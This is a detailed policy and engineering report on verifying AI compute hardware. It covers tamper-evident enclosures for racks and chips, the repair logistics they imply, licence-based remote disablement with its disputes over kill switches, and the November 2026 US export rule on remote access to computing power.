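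Both sides must also trust the gateway. Nobody knows how to check an advanced chip without destroying it, because it has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody can prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors can examine older, simpler chips, but those are slower. If no single gateway is acceptable, the report suggests installing two that different parties designed. Both should produce identical commitments, but only the owner's would keep the data. Even with a perfect gateway, an owner could hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like noise, and the gateway would record it accurately without anyone recognising it.

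### A processor that checks, in a box that shows tampering

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In this design, a guarantee processor monitors the accelerators, checks their activity against a rule and signs a certificate, which the owner can show to others without revealing the model. A secure enclosure protects the processor and its measurements from interference. The processor's design would be public, so that rival states could look for back doors.

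In the 2024 version that Ansari summarises, the processor sits between one AI chip and the outside world. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. In the less strict 2025 version, an enclosure meant to detect cheating only has to make tampering visible. Petrie and Aarne require a chip to disable itself only where the owner has made a promise about future use and might openly break it.

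The proposals also leave open the size of the enclosure, which could surround a chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or even a whole data centre. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around each model of chip. But it contains more parts that can fail, and an attacker who gets through its wall reaches every GPU inside.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor in the network adapter. Third parties can replace the adapter, as Amazon does with its own in its NVL72 systems, and traffic between servers passes through it. The processor could recompute only a random sample of the accelerator's work, for which they suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip.

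In a 72-GPU rack, this choice favours enclosing the whole rack rather than a single tray. If the enclosure holds one tray, its GPUs also exchange data with other trays over NVLink, at up to nine times the network adapter's speed in a Vera Rubin rack, and the guarantee processor would miss most of the traffic. An enclosure around the whole rack keeps NVLink inside, so the adapters sit on nearly every path that leaves. Together they would act as a gateway divided into 72 or more pieces, which avoids forcing the rack's traffic through one machine.

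A large box also needs less encryption, because NVLink traffic between the GPUs stays inside it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5% for its connection to the wider network. This matters less on Blackwell and later GPUs, which have encryption hardware built into NVLink.

### Chip, rack, container and data centre

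| Enclosure | What it holds | What crosses its wall | When a part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One accelerator | Heat, power and all traffic with other chips | Staff replace the sealed unit |
| Rack | 72 accelerators and their fast links | Power, coolant and cables to other racks | Someone opens it, or the part stays dead |
| Shipping container | One or more pods | The same, plus a data link to the verifier | It returns to an inspection site, or the part stays dead |
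| Data centre | Every rack on the site | Staff, deliveries, utilities and outside networks | Inspectors come back to check the replacement |

A chip-sized enclosure can go on early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the circuits under it. The enclosure would have to be thin and conduct heat very well if it sat between the chip and its cooling plate.

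Harack and colleagues propose the container for an army that might agree to have its computers checked but not to reveal where they are. Inspectors from both sides would examine the equipment in a shared facility and close the container. The owner could then take it anywhere as long as it kept sending signed data, but would have to bring it back if contact was lost for more than an agreed number of seconds. The sensors could reveal the container's location, because a rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse in several places and work out the position from when the sensors reacted. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

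A data centre is the easiest to enclose, since it already has walls, guards and cameras. But its perimeter is long, and the report warns that small drones could carry in transmitters unnoticed. Enclosures can also be nested. If both the pod and the building have gateways, an owner has to defeat at least two roots of trust to smuggle data out digitally.

### Coolant, power and cables

Security modules, the small devices that protect cryptographic keys in banks and elsewhere, can sit inside a nearly closed shell, but a rack can't because it needs a continuous supply of power and coolant. A GB300 rack draws up to 142 kilowatts, almost all of which becomes heat. Carrying all of that heat away with water that warms by 10 degrees would take a flow of about 3.4 litres per second. If the water moves at two metres per second, the supply and return pipes must each be nearly five centimetres wide, which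 is wide enough for a probe.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to liquid-cool an enclosed rack. The pipes could pass through the wall and contain a barrier that lets liquid through but blocks tools. Alternatively, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no liquid crosses it. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the box and whose exact shape radio sensors can monitor. A GB200 rack would need to accommodate both liquid and air cooling, because air cools most of the parts other than the GPUs and CPUs.

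Harack and colleagues cite work showing that someone who samples a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the readings, even when confidential computing protects the job. Averaged readings don't carry the same risk and still help a verifier check that the rack is doing roughly what its owner declares. The power shelves hold no model data and, as far as Nvidia's documentation shows, no keys. Putting them outside the wall would let staff replace a failed supply without breaking a seal.

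The thousands of cables are less of an obstacle to enclosing a rack than to enclosing a chip. In a GB200 NVL72, the roughly 5,000 copper NVLink cables run behind the trays, so a wall around the rack encloses them. The cables that must cross the wall are mainly those of the 108 network adapters in the compute trays, along with those of the management ports. The NVL576 would lose this advantage because the fast links between its eight racks would leave each enclosure. It would need either encryption on those links or a wall around all eight racks.

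### Layers of evidence

No single seal or sensor would satisfy a careful verifier, so both proposals combine several. The table sets out what a rack could carry.

| Layer | What it detects | What can defeat it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on doors and panels | That someone opened them | A convincing copy or a careful removal | In use for nuclear materials |
| Opening and vibration sensors | When someone opened or moved the rack | A small hole, or interference with the sensor | Ordinary parts, not yet built for this purpose |
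| Conductive mesh in the walls | Cutting or drilling | The openings for coolant and cables | In use in small security devices |
| Radio sensing inside the box | A new object or a change of shape | Materials that the sensor picks up poorly | Prototype |
| Cameras | Who approached and what they carried | Blind spots and altered footage | Common, but few that an outsider can trust |
| Signed check-ins | A device that goes silent or changes its key | A copied key | Devices can already sign on request |
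| Attended repair | What went in and what came out | A part with a hidden fault | Possible now, but labour-intensive |

The mesh can also identify the rack. A physically unclonable function derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in hardware, in this case the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall would change those properties, so the device could no longer recreate the key or sign anything with it. Unlike a conventional alarm, this needs no battery while the rack is in transit. But recreating the key may take seconds, and a fast attack could finish first, so Petrie and Aarne recommend pairing the function with sensors that react in milliseconds.

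There is little test evidence for these proposals at rack scale. Petrie and Aarne mention a radio-sensing prototype that its developers have tried only with metal probes, and a flexHEG prototype that measures power use at high resolution, but they give no detection rates for either. The best-tested enclosures belong to security modules, which don't have to remove a rack's 142 kilowatts of heat. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four such devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken those four, although an older IBM device had been broken.

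Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to accelerators in data centres would take two to ten person-years of work, and that something could be deployed in one to three years. They treated this as an engineering job, but listed realistic maintenance rates among the unknowns that could change that assessment. In a conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed connecting device attestation to tamper-evident cameras and access records for a whole data centre. He said that much of the technology exists, but that it needs precise standards before a law can require it or an agreement can refer to it.

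Check-ins show why the layers have to be used together. If every device in the rack answers a signed challenge every few seconds, an owner has very little time to alter one unnoticed, provided nobody has copied its key. But Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often break, so a missed check-in is poor evidence of tampering. Replacing a tray takes only minutes, and a dishonest technician would leave the same gap in the record as an honest one, so a camera or an inspector would have to establish what happened during the gap.

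### How often someone opens a rack

Published failure rates count interruptions to training, which are not quite the same as repairs. The earlier estimate of one hardware interruption per rack per month, or about 12 a year, came from the newer of two useful figures, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The estimate treated each compute tray as one of the servers in the study, but a tray holds only four GPUs. If failures scale with the number of GPUs, and the servers held the usual eight, the rate is about six a year.

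The older figure is for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which ran on 16,000 H100s. Petrie and Aarne cite 466 interruptions in 54 days and attribute 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Scaled to 72 GPUs and a full year, that gives at most 11:

466 × 0.78 × (365 ÷ 54) × (72 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 11

This figure is a maximum because some of the 466 interruptions were probably planned. Llama 3 was trained on ordinary servers, and a liquid-cooled rack could be more or less reliable.

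Many of these interruptions end with a restart and no repair, while a failed power supply or switch tray may need replacing even if it never interrupted a job. No published figure shows how far these two effects offset each other. If a quarter of interruptions led to a repair, as assumed earlier for the Vera Rubin rack, staff would open a rack one to three times a year, or six to twelve times if every interruption did. Three openings a year is a reasonable working figure, with twelve as the bad case.

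### Three ways to handle repairs

The site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs would have about 382 racks. If each rack were opened three times a year, the site would have 1,146 repairs a year, or about three a day. At twelve openings per rack, it would have about 13 a day.

**An inspector attends every repair.** Harack and colleagues describe this approach and call for research into its cost. If each repair took an inspector two hours, three repairs a day would take six hours. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five staff, and the bad case would need two on duty. That is affordable at a site with thousands of GPUs, but a company with one rack would have to wait for an inspector to travel there. If the rack had three tray failures a year and each waited three days for an inspector, it would lose only 0.14% of its computing time, because the other 17 trays could keep running. If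 the whole rack had to stop, it would lose 2.5%, or nearly 10% in the bad case.

The inspector can confirm that a tray's key matches the paperwork and that nobody has clipped anything to the cables. But a few minutes beside the rack isn't enough to find a device hidden inside the replacement tray.

**Nobody opens the rack, and dead parts stay in place.** Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. The central switches of an NVL72 help, because losing one GPU does not cut off the others. In Google's grid of accelerators a dead one disrupts the routes through its neighbours. How long the rack would last depends on how much each failure takes with it. If failures strike at random at a steady rate, the number of working GPUs after *t* years is

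72 × e^(−*rt*/*n*)

where *r* is the number of failures per rack per year that would otherwise need a repair, and *n* is the number of units that can fail separately: 18 if each failure disables a tray, 72 if it disables one GPU.

| Failures per year | Working GPUs after four years, if each disables a tray | Working GPUs after four years, if each disables one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 52 | 66 |
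| 3 | 37 | 61 |
| 12 | 5 | 37 |

If a rack has three failures a year and loses a tray each time, it has half its GPUs left after four years. Installing enough spares to make up for that would be too expensive. As a compromise, the rack could be opened once a year with an inspector present. It would then lose an average of 8% of its computing power over the year if failures disable trays, or 2% if they disable single GPUs. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate 1–2% extra cost in ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulator and 20% with strong political backing. By that guess, a regulator could get developers to accept a yearly opening, while a rack closed for life would need strong political backing and fewer failures than the published rates suggest.

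**Sealed trays go into a rack that anyone may open.** Each tray would have its own enclosure, so the operator's staff could swap a failed tray without an inspector. They would send it, still sealed, to a depot where inspectors watch the repair. At three failures per rack, the site would send out 22 trays a week. If each came back after a month, about 96 trays would be away at any time, or 1.4% of the site's total. In the bad case, the share would be 5.6%.

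Sealing each tray instead of the whole rack gives up the main technical advantage of a rack-sized box, because the NVLink cables are outside the seals. Data on those cables would have to be encrypted, and each tray would accept connections only from trays and switches that had proved their identity, as in the composite report for the Vera Rubin rack. The switches that add up numbers in transit would need their own sealed enclosures and guarantee processors, because they have to decrypt the data first. Each rack would then have 27 sealed boxes, and the site would have more than 10,000 seals instead of 382.

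Even so, sealed trays look like the best of the three. Staff already replace whole trays, so the seals would not interrupt their work, and a depot can examine a tray far more thoroughly than an inspector in the aisle can. The rack itself would have no seal, only a signed list of its sealed parts.

### How strong the enclosure has to be

Researchers disagree about the attacker these enclosures should withstand. Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The agency combines accounts of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so a state would have to evade all of these checks at once. It does not rely on containers that nobody can open. On this view, a rack's seal only has to make cheating likely to be detected. Ansari considers physical inspection deployable today but thinks flexHEG still needs research.

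O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They write that anti-tamper techniques must withstand physical attacks by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Present technology doesn't meet that standard. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise the best enclosures now available, though the cost per device is unknown. Harack and colleagues find that even tamper evidence is very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend time and money on defeating it. These works are not independent, since Aarne also co-authored the Oxford report and Petrie the workshop report.

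Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose is clear. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, who cheats only if nobody will notice, from an overt one, who no longer cares about being noticed. A company under domestic law is normally covert and has to worry about whistleblowers as well as inspectors, although dozens of employees were involved in the Volkswagen emissions fraud. A state that remains in a treaty is also covert, but it may have hundreds of specialists, and it may have helped design the enclosure and left a weakness in it. Evidence of tampering is useful against both because they fear discovery. A state that leaves the treaty no longer needs to hide, so only a device that resists attack, or destroys itself in time, would still restrain it.

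The usefulness of seals also depends on how many racks an attacker needs to open. Suppose the owner of the 382 racks has secretly opened some of them, and an inspector examines 40 at random and always recognises a broken seal. If the owner has opened 19 racks, with 1,368 GPUs, the inspector has an 88% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 36% if the owner has opened four racks and 10% if it has opened one. Seals therefore work reasonably well against an owner who wants to hide a large amount of computing power, but do little to stop a thief who needs to open one rack once to copy a model.

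Tamper evidence is therefore enough to support a register of racks, or a treaty that relies on counting them, as long as inspectors can return and a broken seal has consequences. It is not enough for a rule that must keep working after the rack's owner rejects it, such as an operating licence that a state means to ignore. But under the stronger standard that such a rule needs, a false alarm does more damage in a larger enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would burn out a chip when a sensor trips, and a reactive powder that would melt it. In a rack-sized enclosure, with coolant running through the walls and technicians at work several times a year, one false alarm could destroy 72 GPUs, whereas a false alarm from a seal would require only an inspector's visit.

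## An operating licence issued to a whole rack

A broken seal shows a regulator that someone has opened a rack, but a person still has to act on that evidence. Under an operating licence scheme, hardware without a current licence would stop or slow down on its own. No operating licence for a whole rack appears to be in use. The detailed proposals all deal with single chips, so a design for a rack licence has to combine parts of those proposals.

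### How a licence for one chip would work

In January 2024 two American research institutes published versions of the idea. The RAND version, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, has three parts, according to O'Gara and colleagues: a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that limits the chip once the allowance runs out. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the maker or a regulator. Early versions could be added to exported chips through a firmware update and could enforce the export licence, so a buyer that broke its terms could lose the use of chips it already had.

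*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version in detail. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

1. When the chip starts, or uses up its cycles, it looks for a stored licence.
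2. It checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last licence it used, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and adds the cycles to its allowance. If not, it reports that it has no licence and does no computing.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

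Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 5.8 days at two billion cycles per second. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks running time. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could measure, such as energy, arithmetic operations or data sent over NVLink. Using several meters would make tampering harder, because an attacker would have to keep all the readings consistent.

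In 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the hardware this version needed, but it was unclear whether it had enough memory for serial numbers. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits that can record a used licence, and with fewer bits each licence has to last longer.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that avoids that record. The chip generates a nonce and accepts only a licence that the issuer has signed for that nonce. The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. Thousands of separate blocks across the chip repeat the check, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's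 transistors.

The proposals differ on what should happen when a licence expires. In both of Petrie's designs, the chip stops. In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, the chip's performance falls to 1% of normal. At the site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, that would still leave the equivalent of 275 GPUs at full speed, or almost four racks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a third option, a "baseline ruleset" that always permits some safe or small-scale work.

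All three depend on a permission expiring rather than on a command to stop. An owner controls what reaches its chips, so it could block a stop command, but it can't forge a renewal. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider expiry the only reliable remote off-switch.

### Processor features that customers paid to unlock

Intel has sold something similar under a scheme called Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to activate circuits already in its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. *Intel On Demand*, a guide by the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists features that include data-processing accelerators and Software Guard Extensions, Intel's older kind of trusted execution environment.

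Box's *platform/x86*, the change that added Intel's licence driver to Linux, describes how a customer switches on a processor feature. The customer writes a key certificate into memory inside the processor, then loads a token that the processor checks against that certificate before it switches the feature on. According to the Linux kernel documentation, software can write the certificate but not read it back. Some customers paid once, while cloud providers could pay by use. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that Linux 6.2 would be able to read the processor's meter certificates for usage-based billing.

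Intel's On Demand scheme seems to have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* says that the project's public code repository closed to changes in November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says that Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature. Ansari still called On Demand commercially viable in April 2026. Intel had tried the idea before, with an activation code that unlocked extra memory and Hyper-Threading on a single Pentium model. TechRadar says that this earlier attempt drew a hostile reaction and did not last, and concludes that buyers expect to use everything in the hardware they have paid for.

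Intel showed that a processor can check a signed permission and change its behaviour accordingly, but the precedent is narrow. A Xeon without the permission lacked only an optional feature, whereas an unlicensed AI chip would lose nearly all its functions. Intel's one-time activations also needed no renewal, and the customers who disliked the scheme were ordinary companies with no strategic reason to break it.

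### From one chip to a rack

A rack licence needs a component to enforce it. The rack's management software is a poor choice because the owner runs it. The switch chips are better, since they could cut off the fast network when the licence expired. The 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack would then work separately, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run many models but not the largest. Ansari describes a related RAND proposal, Fixed Set, that would allow fast communication only within a preauthorised group of chips. Even with the fast network cut off, the GPUs could still exchange data over the scale-out network, at about a ninth of the speed in a Vera Rubin rack, so a large training run would slow down but not stop.

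Checking the licence inside each GPU is stronger, and the regulator can still sign a single file that all 72 GPUs check. The scheme below combines Petrie's nonces with the composite report described for the Vera Rubin rack, in which every chip signs its firmware measurements and a list of the chips it is linked to. The scheme is an illustration, since nobody appears to have published a design for a whole rack.

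1. Each GPU generates a nonce. The rack's lead attester collects all 72 and sends them to the regulator with a fresh composite report.
2. The regulator compares the report with the current rack inventory. It leaves out any GPU that the switch chips don't report as a neighbour.
3. The regulator signs one licence. It contains the fingerprint of the inventory and, for each remaining GPU, the public key, the nonce and an allowance.
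4. The lead attester copies the licence to every GPU. Each one checks the signature and looks for its own key and nonce.
5. A GPU that finds both adds its allowance and runs. One that doesn't stays idle.

The lead attester can delay a licence but can't alter one. The rack doesn't need an internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests delivering licences to isolated chips on a physical drive, and the rack's report could leave the building the same way. It also proposes making each renewal conditional on reports of the chip's activity or location. Renewal of a rack licence would depend on a report of the rack's contents.

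The renewal period should be short enough to limit how long a diverted rack can run, but long enough for an honest owner to deal with a broken connection. Petrie's 2025 paper assumes two licences a day in one calculation, recommends a validity of days to cover network failures, and uses monthly licences for a variant without cryptography. Petrie and colleagues also suggest requiring every chip to install new firmware about every three months. A week seems reasonable for a rack. An owner who broke the rules the day after a renewal could then run it for at most six more days.

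When a technician replaces a compute tray, the other 68 GPUs keep their allowances. The four new ones start at zero and stay idle until the regulator signs a supplementary licence for them, which it does once the rack has a new version of its inventory. If this took a day, the rack would lose about 0.05% of its computing time to three such repairs a year. If every change to the inventory cancelled the whole licence, all 72 GPUs would have to wait and the loss would be 0.8%.

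The old tray loses its allowance when the technician pulls it out, because that cuts its power. Its GPUs can't run anywhere else until the regulator signs an allowance for them there. Someone might keep the tray powered by a battery while moving it, but the allowance would still expire at the end of that week.

### One licence or 72

With weekly renewals, the two arrangements compare as follows.

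| | One licence per rack | 72 licences per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals a year, one rack | 52 | 3,744 |
| Renewals a year, site of 382 racks | About 20,000 | About 1.4 million |
| One renewal goes missing | 72 GPUs stop | One GPU stops |
| One GPU breaks | The next licence omits it | Its licence lapses |
| Owner sells a compute tray | Seller's and buyer's inventories both change | Buyer applies with four identity numbers |
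| Owner moves a tray to another rack without notice | Its GPUs stop until the regulator approves the move | Its GPUs can go on renewing |

The first two rows matter less than they seem to because computers do the signing. Petrie's 2025 calculation assumes that each chip has 1,000 blocks, each renewed twice a day. The site with 27,500 GPUs would then need 55 million signatures a day, or about 640 a second, which one ordinary server could produce. Having fewer licences saves work mainly when something goes wrong and a person has to review the case.

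The two arrangements also differ less in practice when a renewal fails to arrive. A broken network connection or a failure at the regulator's office would stop every GPU on the site under either one. A rack licence does worse when the fault is local, for example when a lead attester fails or a regulator disputes one tray and withholds the whole file. The regulator can avoid the second problem by signing for the 68 undisputed GPUs.

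Chip and rack licences differ most when hardware is moved. A chip licence applies wherever the chip is and whatever it is connected to. In the earlier example of trays kept permanently "under repair", the owner could renew chip licences for all 400 GPUs every week. Under a rack licence, the regulator would leave those GPUs out because no switch in their own racks would report them as neighbours.

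Second-hand sales are easier to accommodate if licences cover individual chips rather than whole racks. A university that bought one second-hand tray would have no rack to add it to, and so no rack licence to run it under. A regulator could allow for this by issuing individual licences for small numbers of GPUs, but it would need to set a limit per owner so that nobody could avoid the rack licence by buying a rack in 18 small purchases.

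### Who would hold the signing key

The maker is the most convenient issuer, because it already certifies the chips and runs servers that could deliver the licences. Petrie argued in 2024 against letting it decide who gets a licence, since a company might approve customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. He would have a regulator sign the licences and the maker deliver them.

If the licence check runs in firmware, whoever holds the maker's signing key can remove the check or replace the regulator's public key, because the maker signs the firmware that contains both. Petrie's later design avoids this by building the public key into the circuit. The key then can't be replaced if the matching private key is stolen, so he suggests different keys for different batches of chips.

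A single government could issue licences for hardware sold under its own export rules, or use them more broadly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the mechanism a pause button, because a central authority could halt large-scale AI work on chips already in use by declining to renew their licences. A pause would take effect more slowly if owners had saved up licences, which the 2024 design allows. To prevent this, Petrie proposes issuing a new licence only after the chip attests that it has used the previous one.

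Several governments could share the key. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that must be signed by any one of a group of states, by a majority or by all of them. With six states, the choice has these consequences.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | States that can block renewal together | Keys that can be lost without disabling racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Any four | 4 | 3 | 2 |
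| All six | 6 | 1 | 0 |

If one signature is enough, each state can license its own racks even if the other five object, so the licence would not restrain a state that broke the agreement. If all six must sign, any state can switch off the others' racks by doing nothing. Requiring four signatures avoids both extremes, but a missing signature still counts as a refusal, so a slow official has the same effect as a hostile one. Ansari found no prototype of a related scheme that requires several parties to approve a training run before it starts, and lists unresponsive signatories among that scheme's unsolved problems.

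### The dispute over kill switches

Critics call an operating licence a kill switch, and so do some supporters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include firmware licences, counting one that includes both.

The most practical objection is that a lapse could shut down services people depend on, such as a hospital's diagnostic system. Petrie replies that licences lasting several days leave time to restore a connection or to send new ones by satellite or courier. This works if only the network fails, but not if the power fails too. In his 2025 design the allowance returns to zero at every start, so a storm that cut both power and communications would leave the racks unusable until a courier arrived. The 2024 design is less vulnerable because its chips can store spare licences. A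 small reserve for use after a restart would also solve the problem, but it would let a thief run the racks for the same few hours or days.

The baseline ruleset is a more complete answer. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as an approved model running with its safeguards, and that chips would run these even without a licence. But the permission could be irrevocable, and people may discover a model's dangers only after years of use. Always allowing small clusters instead would suit a rack poorly, because the rack would have to limit its outside connections as well as its fast network to stop the owner from joining many small clusters into a large one.

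Governments can already shut down a data centre within their own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a whole facility as the last resort of their proposed regime. A licence therefore mainly adds power over racks in other countries. For a hospital in the issuer's own country, it gives the government little new power and adds a way for things to fail by accident.

Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. The usual defences are to split the key among several parties, keep each part in specialised hardware, and limit each key to one batch of chips. A rack licence allows another defence, because separate organisations could sign the inventories and the licences. A thief with only the licence key could then keep registered racks running but could not add unregistered GPUs. If the key were destroyed, every chip would stop when its allowance ran out,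 so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places. If firmware enforces the licence and the maker signs a flawed version, owners can go on exploiting the flaw on any chip that hasn't been locked against old versions.

Coercion is harder to answer. A government that can refuse renewals could threaten to do so in a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Ansari considers this the principal objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find that much leverage unacceptable. Sharing the key or guaranteeing a baseline of permitted work would weaken the threat and legitimate enforcement equally. Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments as a partial solution. An owner or state would lock its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, on condition that its rivals did the same, and no outsider could tighten the rule during that period. This would suit rivals negotiating as equals much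 better than a small country buying American racks.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a permanent mechanism outside the user's control, and contrasted it with optional software that the user controls. The political background was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" in controlled AI chips before export, possibly including periodic checks of their location. A location check would amount to a kill switch only if a chip that failed it had to stop working.

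CNAS replies that an operating licence needs neither secret access nor monitoring of users. The chip only has to check a signature, and the designers could publish how it does so. Nvidia's chips already do something similar, since an H100 won't start with firmware that fails its authentication check. The company also restricted cryptocurrency mining on its products in 2021. Reber's argument is therefore weak against signature checks in general, but it is stronger against a lock shared by every chip, because one design flaw could let an attacker disable hardware around the world. Petrie's 2025 paper makes preventing this a security requirement, but nobody appears to have built a chip on which to test it.

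The last objection is that buyers would go elsewhere. CNAS answers that the supply chain for the most advanced chips is in a few allied countries, so only those countries would have to agree on a common requirement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. But Huawei already sells its own 384-accelerator system, and CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

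CNAS also proposes rewarding makers that add the security features. Its 2024 report recommends binding promises about their future access to export markets. CNAS (2024), published that December, recommends exempting chips with an agreed set of features from new export restrictions. Under such a bargain, a buyer whom the rules would otherwise exclude could get a licensed rack instead of no American rack at all. A licensed rack is a worse product for a buyer who can already get an unrestricted one, so demand for licensed racks would depend on how strict the export rules were.

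## The US rule of November 2026: counting performance, not racks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, tightened its rules on 19 November 2026. Under its interim final rule, suppliers may need a licence to equip a foreign data centre that rents computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast chips can calculate. One new 72-GPU rack from Nvidia or AMD is rated close to that, but exporters have to add up the TPP of the chips rather than count racks.

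### How US law classes a rack

US export law sorts controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other assemblies that contain them. Some products have a different number for another reason, such as their encryption, and fall under paragraphs ending in ".z". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists nine such paragraphs among the items the new rule covers.

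A board, tray or rack falls under 4A090 if it holds even one controlled GPU, so a rack has no legal class apart from its chips. A compute tray stays controlled after a technician removes it from the rack, but an empty cabinet does not fall under 4A090.

The rule measures a chip by its TPP, which the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines as twice the peak multiply-accumulate rate times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate, the basic arithmetic step in AI models, multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

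TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per number)

The 2 is there because makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia's H100 performs 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. This lets BIS compare chips whose makers quote speeds for different number formats. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most restricted class of 3A090, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

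The regulations in force in August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required a licence applicant to calculate the aggregate TPP of each item "by adding the TPP for each integrated circuit". A rack of 72 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, therefore has an aggregate TPP of 2,592,000.

The sum takes no account of how the chips are connected, so 576 GPUs have the same total TPP whether they form one NVL576 or eight separate domains. BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, included a test of interconnect speed. A year later BIS replaced it with performance density, which relates TPP to the area of the chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

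### What the rule requires

Before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to ship these chips and computers to about 40 countries. They also needed one to ship to a recipient anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. But in 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to export control, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It therefore seemed that a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

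The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close this route. (The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules had "AI", because of an executive order.) A new section, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered hardware when the supplier knows the hardware is going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from Macau or a D:5 country direct or indirect access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS will review applications case by case.

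"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. It has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

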